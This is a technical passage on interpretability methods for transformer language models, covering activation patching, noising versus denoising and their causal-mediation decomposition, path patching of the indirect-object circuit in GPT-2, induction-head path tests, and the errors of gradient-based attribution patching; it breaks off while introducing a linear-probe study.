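The total effect on a set of sentences called Winobias was 0.25 in GPT-2 small and 1.05 in GPT-2 XL, the largest version. Vig and colleagues calculated these figures after discarding every sentence with a negative total effect and then the weakest quarter of the rest. That left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small, and the effect on all 160 was 0.115. The same kind of selection may explain why even an untrained copy of the model scored 0.07.

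The indirect effects were concentrated in a few heads. Vig and colleagues added heads to a set one at a time, each time choosing the head that most increased the joint effect, and found that 10 heads matched the effect of changing all 144 at once. The first six came from two neighbouring layers in the middle of the model. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the total for all 144 reflects some cancellation.

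The heads also seemed to work largely independently. Across GPT-2 sizes, the sum of the heads' separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%. By contrast, in another experiment that replaced words such as "nurse" with "man", the separate effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3.

For the heads with the largest indirect effects, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this surprising in such a non-linear model. The effects add up if changing a head's attention has the same effect whether the rest of the model sees "she" or "he", so they compared the effect in these two cases for every head and sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, which means the two effects agreed closely on average. The line explained 78% of the variation,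 so there could still be sizeable interactions in particular sentences.

Sparse indirect effects and approximate additivity also appeared in two other models that predict text from left to right. In BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, the pattern depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

### How patching relates to ablation

Most later researchers patch the head's whole output. Putting its counterfactual value into a clean run is called noising, and the average effect is

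$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(x, x) - Y(x, x')\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x;\, h \leftarrow a(x'))\big]$$

where $a(x')$ is the head's output on the counterfactual prompt. The right-hand side is an ablation effect with $z = a(x')$. Noising with a matched prompt is therefore the same operation as resample ablation from that prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda list them as two names for one technique. The only difference left is whether $x'$ is a random prompt or a matched one.

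Mueller and colleagues define an indirect effect more broadly, as the change in the output when a mediator moves from its natural value to some other value, which may come from another prompt, be an average or be zero. By that definition, every ablation effect is an indirect effect. The stricter definition seems more useful because it keeps the change of prompt as the cause. A head's average output is usually a value that no prompt produces, so it cannot represent the head's response to a change of prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid mean ablation in their main experiments for this reason.

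Patching and zero ablation can disagree even in a model with no interactions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this for a simplified one-block model in which a component has activation $\alpha(x)$ and the output depends on it through a factor $\beta$. Patching a value from prompt $x_A$ into a run on $x_B$ changes the output by $\beta[\alpha(x_A) - \alpha(x_B)]$, while removing the component changes it by $\beta\alpha(x_B)$. Either change can be large while the other is small. If a head adds 5 to the logit difference on one prompt and 4 on the other, patching changes the logit difference by 1, while removing the head changes it by 4 or 5, depending on the prompt.

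A noising score, like any ablation effect, combines all the routes from the head to the logits. Single-head patching measures how much of the prompt's effect the head mediates, but not which route the effect takes after the head. Separating those routes requires path-specific interventions, which let only chosen later components receive the changed value.

Mediation adds a specific cause, a total effect to compare the head's score with, and a second experiment that runs in the opposite direction.

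### The four-run decomposition

In the second experiment, called denoising, the experimenter puts the head's clean value into a run on the counterfactual prompt. Noising, denoising and the two unmodified runs together cover all four combinations of prompt and head value.

| Run | Prompt for the rest of the model | Source of the head's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Clean | $Y(x, x)$ |
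| Noising | Clean | Counterfactual | $Y(x, x')$ |
| Denoising | Counterfactual | Clean | $Y(x', x)$ |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | $Y(x', x')$ |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two experiments estimate different quantities. Denoising gives what they call the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising gives what they call the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(x', x) - Y(x', x')$$
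$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x')$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

$$\mathrm{INT} = Y(x, x) - Y(x, x') - Y(x', x) + Y(x', x')$$

So $\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}$. The remaining part of the total is the pure direct effect, $\mathrm{PDE} = Y(x, x') - Y(x', x')$, which is what the prompt change does when the head keeps its counterfactual value. Adding the three parts cancels every mixed run and leaves

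$$\mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT} = Y(x, x) - Y(x', x')$$

The interaction measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. This dependence is hard to avoid in a transformer, because later components apply non-linear functions to the sum of the head's output and everything that bypassed the head.

This naming convention differs from Pearl's. His natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the prompt at its starting value, so if the starting prompt is the counterfactual one, it is what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call PIE. They follow a later convention from epidemiology and use NIE for the noising effect, because noising is the more common experiment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also call the noising effect a natural indirect effect, but they use Pearl's definition with the clean prompt as the starting point. Readers therefore can't tell from the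 term alone which experiment a researcher ran.

The word "pure" can also mislead, because the two prompts are interchangeable in the algebra and the choice of starting point determines which effect is called pure. If the clean prompt is the starting point, noising gives the pure effect, apart from a minus sign, and denoising gives the one that includes the interaction. The interaction has the same value either way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that flows exclusively through the head, which can mislead by suggesting that interaction contaminates NIE.

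More neutrally, PIE measures the head against a counterfactual background and NIE measures it against a clean one. NIE at least uses the background in which the head normally operates, which helps when explaining what the model does on the clean prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the interaction as useful information about the head and do not recommend discarding it.

### Sufficiency and necessity

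Two simple rules show how far apart PIE and NIE can be. Suppose the head and the rest of the model each carry a signal on the clean prompt but not on the counterfactual prompt. Under an OR rule, the output is 1 if at least one of them carries the signal, and under an AND rule, it is 1 only if both do. The table adds a third case in which each signal contributes one half.

| Rule | Clean | Noising | Denoising | Counterfactual | PIE | NIE | INT |
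|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Addition | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Under the OR rule, noising the head has no effect because the rest of the model still carries the signal, while denoising the head alone restores the output. Under the AND rule, removing either signal destroys the output, and restoring only one has no effect. The AND rule also describes Pearl's patient, who needed both the drug and the aspirin.

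Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difference by saying that denoising tests whether a head's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether that value is necessary to maintain it. In the OR case the head is sufficient but not necessary, and in the AND case it is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures arise in transformers when one head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads are redundant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* makes the same point about redundancy for any number of components. If each can change the answer alone, patching one will change it whatever the others do.

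A sufficient component can also depend on others that the same experiment doesn't identify. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. With random words as the counterfactual prompt, denoising the neuron restores the answer but denoising the head does not, since "Peace" is still missing. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron. The neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect, so restoring the answer by denoising the neuron doesn't show that the head was unnecessary.

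The result of an automated search can depend on the order of the tests. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an AND rule with two inputs, where the search starts from the counterfactual run and restores one input at a time. Restoring the first input changes nothing, so the search classes it as irrelevant but leaves its clean value in place. Restoring the second input then changes the output, because both inputs now have their clean values, so the search keeps the second input. In the opposite order, it would keep the first. Noising finds both, because removing either one breaks the behaviour.

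### Where the two scores disagree

If real heads mostly followed the addition rule, the choice between noising and denoising would hardly matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by computing both scores for every attention head on several tasks and correlating the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the counterfactual prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the three-name version was 0.15.

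The model and the task are the same in the figures of 0.919 and 0.509, so the change of counterfactual prompt alone accounts for the difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain why with a bound on the interaction. Let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream, at the point where the head writes to it, into the logit difference. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the head. Starting from the counterfactual stream $z'$, define

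$$g(s, t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

The four runs are the corners of this function, where $s$ and $t$ are each 0 or 1. The interaction is the change produced by moving $s$ when $t = 1$, minus the change produced by moving $s$ when $t = 0$. It therefore equals the mixed second derivative of $g$, summed over the whole square:

$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt$$

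A second derivative measures curvature, and this one contains a factor of $\delta_M$ and a factor of $\delta_B$. That gives the bound

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\;\|\delta_B\|\;\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

where the last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ anywhere in the region between the four runs. The interaction must be small if the prompt change barely moves the head, barely moves the rest of the stream, or leaves both in a region where later layers behave almost linearly. If any of these three factors is zero, the interaction is zero.

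The bound only limits the size of the interaction, so very different prompts won't necessarily produce a large one. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues did find a relationship in six heads with different roles in the indirect object circuit. As they gradually moved the patched value from clean to counterfactual, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

They offer the same bound as an explanation for the near-additivity that Vig and colleagues found, since swapping "she" for "he" is a small change. The explanation is plausible, but their own rank correlation for gender bias in GPT-2 small was only 0.603, so a small edit to the text doesn't guarantee that the two rankings will agree. This correlation is not directly comparable with the result from Vig and colleagues, who changed attention weights and compared the sizes of effects, because it comes from patching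 whole outputs and compares ranks.

Some tests of these methods may also be too easy because the models tested show little of this interaction. Researchers sometimes evaluate circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from a known program, so that they know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component. Compilation stores each variable separately in the residual stream, and most operations use only variables whose effects add. A method could therefore work well on these models but less well on GPT-2.

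### What each ranking misses

The heads of the indirect object circuit illustrate the disagreement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a normal sentence and a counterfactual one containing three unrelated names. The table gives their average scores for nine of the circuit's 26 heads, in units of logit difference, and each head's rank among all 144.

| Head | Class | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
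|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | 0.378 (10) | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | +0.451 |
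| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 (143) | −0.828 (143) | +0.021 |

Denoising ranks the three main name movers, the heads that write the answer into the logits, highest. Noising ranks all three lower, and head 9.6 falls from second place to third from the bottom. Its score under noising is negative, which means that the logit difference rises when the head receives its counterfactual value. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment would conclude that this head hurts performance on the task.

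Backup name movers also rank lower by NIE than by PIE. The four of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified as behaving most like ordinary name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Negative interaction of this kind resembles the OR rule, in which a head matters less when the rest of the model is working normally. It doesn't identify which components make the head less important, or prove that the head duplicates the name movers. Establishing that requires intervening on several heads at once.

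Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. Nine heads belong to the duplicate token, induction and previous token classes, which detect that a name has occurred twice and record where. The circuit has 26 heads, and all nine of these rank in the top 26 by NIE. Only head 5.5 does by PIE, at 19th. Ranking heads by denoising would therefore find the heads that output the name but almost none of those that determine which name to output.

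Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute these low scores to the counterfactual prompt, which has no repeated name for the nine heads to detect. That explanation seems incomplete, because denoising restores each head's clean output, which already includes the result of the detection. But the counterfactual prompt normally contains neither Mary nor John, so even if a restored signal reaches the name movers and changes where they attend, there is no "Mary" for them to copy. Denoising a name mover avoids this problem because its clean output already contains Mary's name. The upstream heads would then follow the AND rule, since their signal and the candidate names are both necessary.

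The negative name movers rank last by both scores, so the methods can agree about a head even when the correlation across all heads is low. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts was larger than the absolute value of its average. An average near zero could come from a head that rarely matters or from one that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

Running both experiments is practical in a small model. The two unmodified runs can be reused for every head, so testing 144 heads takes 288 patched runs per pair of prompts, compared with 144 for one experiment. A large PIE and a small NIE suggest that the head can produce the behaviour but that the model can usually produce it without the head. A small PIE and a large NIE suggest that the head depends on conditions that the counterfactual prompt removes. These are still hypotheses about the head, because different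 arrangements of components can produce the same pair of scores.

### Whether the prompts differ in only one feature

All of these scores describe the difference between two prompts. To say that a head mediates gender, or the repetition of a name, a researcher also has to assume that the prompts differ in that feature and in nothing else that affects the output.

The assumption is weak in the neuron experiment by Vig and colleagues, which changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". In their worked example, the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" rose from about 0.14 to 13.1. The edit changes the stereotype, but it also removes the occupation and adds a word that explicitly means a male person. Comparing "nurse" with "woman" would be a useful control, because a neuron that also responded strongly to that change could hardly be responding only to the difference between female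 and male.

Changing "she" to "he" is cleaner, but it can still affect the output in more than one way. Vig and colleagues suggest that the word "he" may make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions. This association would count towards the total effect even if it had nothing to do with whether the pronoun refers to the nurse or the farmer. Mediation analysis helps because an effect that depends on the pronoun alone need not pass through the attention weights.

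An unwanted difference can also pass through a head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. An experimenter looking for components that store facts about animals would also find components that track how common each animal's name is. They correct for this by including matching prompts that ask which animal is smaller. Suppose the choice is between a cat and a horse, and a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "cat" because it is the more common name. The head lowers the logit difference by 0.5 when the right answer is "horse" and raises it by 0.5 when the right answer is "cat", so its average contribution is zero. A head that supports the right answer in both cases still has a positive average contribution.

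The drawback of this remedy is that averaging cancels real effects as readily as unwanted ones. A head that helps with one question and hurts with the other would also score zero, although it affects every answer. Looking at the two sets of prompts separately before averaging would reveal such a head.

A more general check is to repeat the experiment with several counterfactual prompts that each change something different. Heimersheim and Nanda do this in the Nobel example by replacing only "Nobel" and then only "Peace", which separates the components that depend on each word. They recommend narrow changes when searching for components and a wide range of changes when testing a finished circuit. Narrow changes also reduce the tendency of denoising to detect too little and of noising to detect too much.

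For indirect object identification, this check changes the answer considerably. With three unrelated names, noising ranks induction head 5.5 second among all 144 heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead, 5.5 and the other three induction heads all fell outside the top 26. Heads that track position would be expected to fall like this if the swap leaves the repeated name where it was. PIE and NIE agreed much better when the names were swapped, but on a ranking that omits the induction heads. Agreement between the two scores is therefore not evidence that a pair of prompts reveals the whole circuit.

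The three-name prompt has the opposite weakness, because it changes the names as well as whether any name is repeated. A prompt that kept Mary and John in the opening clause but made a third person the giver would remove the repetition and leave both candidate names available to copy. If the duplicate token and induction heads score almost nothing under denoising because the names are missing, their pure indirect effects should rise when this prompt is used instead.

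## Tracing the pathway from a head to the output

Ablation and noising scores combine every route from a head to the logits, so two heads that do different things can get the same score. For example, an invented model has to complete the sentence about Mary and John. Head A, at the final "to", copies the names it attends to, and full attention to a name adds 3 to that name's logit. Head B, in an earlier layer, affects only A's query. With B's contribution, A attends to "Mary". Without it, A splits its attention equally between "Mary" and the first "John", adding 1.5 to each name's logit. No other component favours either name.

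The intact model's logit difference is 3. Removing either A or B lowers it to 0. Without A, nothing raises either name, and without B, A raises both names equally. Replacing either head's output with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names also lowers the difference to 0. The experimenter can distinguish the heads only by changing one connection at a time.

| What the experimenter changes | Drop for head A | Drop for head B |
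|---|---|---|
| The head's whole output | 3 | 3 |
| Only its connection to the logits | 3 | 0 |
| Only its connection to A's query | – | 3 |
| Only its connection to A's keys or values | – | 0 |

Scores for separate connections are not shares of a total. A and B each score 3, and their sum of 6 is twice the logit difference because the two experiments cut the same pathway in different places.

### Direct logit attribution

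Measuring the last link, from a head to the logits, takes no intervention at all. A researcher can run the model once and calculate each head's term in the logit difference:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(h) = \frac{(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot h_{\text{end}}}{s}$$

Here $h_{\text{end}}$ is the head's output at the last position and $s$ is the factor by which the final normalisation divides the stream. This calculation is called direct logit attribution, and in the example it gives 3 for A and 0 for B.

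The terms add up only if the researcher holds $s$ at its value from the intact run, but $s$ depends on the length of the whole stream. Suppose the stream has length 10, and a head contributes a vector of length 6 at right angles to the rest of the stream and to both names' unembedding vectors. The head's attribution is zero, but removing it shortens the stream to 8. Normalisation then scales up the remaining contributions, and a logit difference of 3 becomes 3.75. Wang and colleagues left out the normalisation when they projected heads' outputs onto the names' vectors. They had tried several approximations to it, which were complicated and gave similar results.

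The more serious limitation is that attribution leaves out the head's effects through later components that read its output. B's score of zero correctly measures its direct effect on the model's output, but not its overall importance. Attribution also includes in a head's score any vector the head writes on every prompt, whether or not that vector depends on the names.

### Path patching, run by run

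To measure a connection between two heads, the experimenter has to change what one head receives from the other and nothing else. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose. It is a noising experiment confined to one connection, which runs from a sender head to a receiver. The receiver is either the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

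1. The counterfactual run: run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store the sender's output.
2. The clean run: run it on the clean prompt and store every head's output.
3. The recording run: run it on the clean prompt with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Freeze every other head at its clean output, but recompute the MLPs and normalisations. Record what the receiver's input would now be.
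4. The measuring run: run it on the clean prompt with the sender back to normal. Overwrite the receiver's input with the recorded value, recompute everything downstream, and compare the logit difference with the clean run's.

For B's connection to A's query, let $b$ and $b'$ be B's clean and counterfactual outputs at the last position. If no MLP between the two heads responds, and setting normalisation aside, the recorded query is

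$$q' = W_Q\,(x_{\text{end}} + b' - b)$$

A then runs with this query and its ordinary keys and values.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route to the receiver that passes through a third head. The MLPs are not frozen, so a "direct" connection in this procedure includes routes through MLPs. A head's path patching score for the logits can therefore differ from its direct logit attribution. For example, a head that affects the logits only through later MLPs has a nonzero path patching score but a direct logit attribution of zero.

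The measuring run also lets everything after the receiver change, so the score for B's connection to A's query includes effects through every route from A to the logits. A has only one such route in the invented model, but a real receiver may have many.

### Working backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues found most of the circuit for indirect object identification by repeating this experiment from the output towards the input. At each step they treated the heads they had just found as the receivers and looked for the senders that mattered most. They used their three-name counterfactual prompts and averaged each score over more than 200 pairs.

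| Receiver | Position of the sender's output | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | Final "to" | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; in the opposite direction, 10.7 and 11.10 |
| Queries of the name movers | Final "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of the induction heads | "went" | 2.2, 4.11 |

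Path patching the connection from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 to the logits sharply lowered the logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the whole output of head 9.6 with similar prompts raised the difference instead. The main difference between the two experiments is that later heads can respond only when the whole head is noised.

A connection's score shows that the connection matters but not what the sending head does, so Wang and colleagues examined the heads separately at each step. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

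To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at each name after the first MLP. They multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, to simulate the head attending only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. With the sign of $W_{OV}$ reversed, the figure was 98% for the two heads with the opposite effect and 12% for an average head.

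Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers' attention, testing only their queries. They reasoned that the values simply copy tokens, and that the key at "Mary" could hold little about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. The argument is sensible, but the search would have missed any head that worked by changing the name movers' keys. Patching the connections from all four S-inhibition heads to the queries at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

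The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Yet their output contains information about the position of the first "John", which they barely attend to. Some earlier head must have moved that information to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues next patched the S-inhibition heads' values. They found no significant effect through these heads' queries.

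Separating the three inputs also revealed that one head can have opposing effects. The duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but apparently work against it through their keys, and a whole-head score would combine the two effects. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied the same method, path patching, to a seemingly different task and found a circuit that uses most of the same components.

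### How much of induction the standard pathway explains

Wang and colleagues measured what a model loses when one connection changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reverse the test. A researcher lists every path that supposedly matters, feeds counterfactual text into all the others, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. To do this they give each path its own copy of the input. For the network with two blocks, the four copies are

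$$y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

When all four copies are the same, this is the ordinary network. To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use what $f_0$ computes, the researcher puts counterfactual text into $x_3$ alone. If the claim is right, the output should not change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, which means predicting "B" when "A" recurs in a text that earlier contained "A B". Their model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs, and they ran it on 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. They tested the simple mechanism Elhage and colleagues had described, in which a previous token head labels "B" so that an induction head can find and copy it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identified one previous token head, 0.0, and two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6.

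The mechanism makes a claim about each of the induction heads' inputs. The value should depend only on the token "B" and the query only on the current "A", in both cases through the skip connection. The key should depend only on what the previous token head wrote. The score for a set of paths is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta L_{\text{listed paths kept}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta L_{\text{no paths kept}}|}$$

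where $\Delta L$ is the change in the model's loss on one token. The denominator comes from feeding counterfactual text into every path through the two induction heads, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average.

| Paths kept | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simple mechanism | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Adding single tokens through any first-layer head | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
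| Adding a window of three recent tokens | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Adding the copied word's own token to head 1.5's keys | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The simple mechanism explained just over a quarter of what the two heads do. Each later row came from finding where the previous one failed. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so the induction heads can read a token through them as well as directly. Other first-layer heads attend to several recent tokens, which lets the model match a longer phrase before copying the next word.

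The last improvement came from looking at individual words. When the researchers kept only the listed paths for head 1.5, the model did worse on repeated names such as "Newport". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that this head also raises the probability of earlier words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Their figures support this, since before the improvement the listed paths explained about 76% of the effect on words that induction helps to predict, but only about 46% on uncommon repeated words.

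The pathway that Elhage and colleagues described is therefore real, but it is far from a complete account of these heads. Even the longest list left more than a quarter of the effect unexplained, and this model is much simpler than GPT-2. Using text chosen to require induction would have given the simple mechanism a better score and hidden the second function of head 1.5.

A high score does not show that a list is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. A list that includes any majority of them fully explains the behaviour, even though it omits the rest. Paths can also cancel. If $f_0$ erases some of the input by writing approximately $-x$, then changing either $x$ or $f_0(x)$ alone alters the output, but changing both together does not.

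### The number of connections

Testing every connection between heads takes a lot of computation, even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head can connect to any head in a later layer. That makes 9,504 pairs of heads, or 28,512 connections when queries, keys and values are counted separately. One recording run per sender can supply the changed inputs for all its receivers, but every connection needs its own measuring run. With 200 pairs of prompts, an exhaustive search takes about 5.7 million runs. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers of 25 heads, has about 2.1 million such connections.

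The backward search is computationally feasible because it tests only connections into heads that the researcher has already found. But if an important head is never used as a receiver, the search will miss any head that affects the output only through that head.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a head's output gives the effect of a very small change in that output. Multiplying it by the whole change between the two prompts gives

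$$\widehat{\Delta\mathrm{LD}} = (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the clean and counterfactual outputs and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component at once. The savings are enormous in a large model: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Edge attribution patching extends the idea to connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

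Linear estimates of patching effects can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with the true effects for individual connections and found that they explained only 27% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In the most extreme case, the true effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, while the linear estimate kept growing.

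Saturated attention causes the opposite error. In the invented model, suppose A's comparison score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 8, so that 0.9997 of A's attention goes to "Mary". Removing B's contribution makes the scores equal, so the attention on "Mary" falls to 0.5 and the logit difference falls by 3. But near 0.9997 the softmax is almost flat, and a small change in the query has hardly any effect. Attribution patching therefore estimates a drop of only 0.016, which would make B's connection to A's query look irrelevant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that an attention weight of $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has moved by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 8 for the weight on "John" here.

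Kramár and colleagues correct this with an improved method, AtP\*. For each query, they calculate the attention weights that the counterfactual query would produce with the clean keys, then apply the linear estimate only to the steps after the attention weights. In the example, the weight on "Mary" falls by half and the weight on "John" rises by half, which gives the correct drop of 3. They make an equivalent correction for keys, and the two corrections together take less compute than two more forward passes.

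AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head contributes 2 to the logit difference directly and −1.8 through later components, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values.

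The evidence that cancellation caused the errors is incomplete. Kramár and colleagues highlight three components that this change recovered. For two of them, the direct contributions were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct contribution. In the prompts they show for the model Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the correction to queries and keys.

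A more general source of error is that the rest of the network curves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error for a change $\delta$ in a component's activation as

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. This curvature belongs to everything downstream and not just to the component itself. Across three model families, they found that it was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature made them worse than leaving them alone.

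One additional backward pass gives the quadratic term. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the linear estimate to get a reliability score, and treat scores near 1 or above as a warning. B's connection to A's query would score 4, so this test would flag the mistake. But adding the quadratic term would not fix the estimate, which would rise only from 0.016 to 0.08 because the curvature at the starting point is also tiny.

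The remedy is to take several steps between the clean and counterfactual values. Integrated gradients does this by averaging the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LD} = (a' - a)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}\Big|_{a + t(a'-a)}\,dt$$

Integrated gradients is exact in principle for a single component, but in practice its error depends on the number of steps. It requires one backward pass per step for each component, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take about 25 days per task on one GPU for models with 8 billion parameters or more. Their method corrects for curvature at each step, so it needs fewer steps. On their hardest test, it was more accurate than integrated gradients and used less than a third of the computation.

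For most purposes, a gradient estimate is a way to decide which components to patch. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the highest-ranked components to remove false positives. They then patch random groups of the rest to put an upper bound on any effect the ranking missed.

### Connections visible in the weights

A researcher can also look for connections without running any prompts. A later head can read what an earlier head writes only if the directions in which the earlier one writes overlap with those in which the later one reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures this overlap for every pair of heads with a score that Elhage and colleagues had devised for individual pairs:

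$$C = \frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|}$$

$W$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$. For a connection through values, $R$ is the later head's $W_{OV}$. For a connection through queries or keys, $R$ is the product of the later head's query and key matrices. The norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 when the two heads use entirely separate directions. Even when their orientations are random, $C^2$ averages one over the width of the residual stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

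Of the 28,512 connections between heads in GPT-2 small, 1,051 stood out from others of the same type and distance. Computing the whole map of connections, including MLP neurons, took 15 seconds. The map was computed without any examples of induction, but it ranked head 4.11 as the strongest source for the keys of all five heads that behavioural tests identify as induction heads. Wang and colleagues had found the same head by patching the keys of their induction heads.

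The map also divides GPT-2 small's heads into five groups, each made up of heads that share many connections. One group of 30 contains all five induction heads. Fixing the outputs of all 30 at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to predict a repeated sequence of random tokens, while doing so to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8%. Doing so to random sets of the same size, with the same number of heads in each layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The group contains much of what the model needs for induction, but because the test removed whole heads, it does not show that any particular connection between them carries information.

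Direct communication requires overlap in the weights, but many overlapping pairs may never use the connection on a given task. The 2026 study notes that its map shows potential connectivity. The map provides candidates for path patching with little compute, and saturated attention on the chosen prompts cannot make it miss a connection, as it can with a gradient.

### What a route carries

Finding a route leaves open what information passes along it. One common way to find out is to train a linear probe, a simple regression that tries to read a quantity from the network's activations. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show that a probe can give the wrong answer. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, with $D$ specifying which digit. The formula is

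$$y = \left\lfloor N / B^D \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

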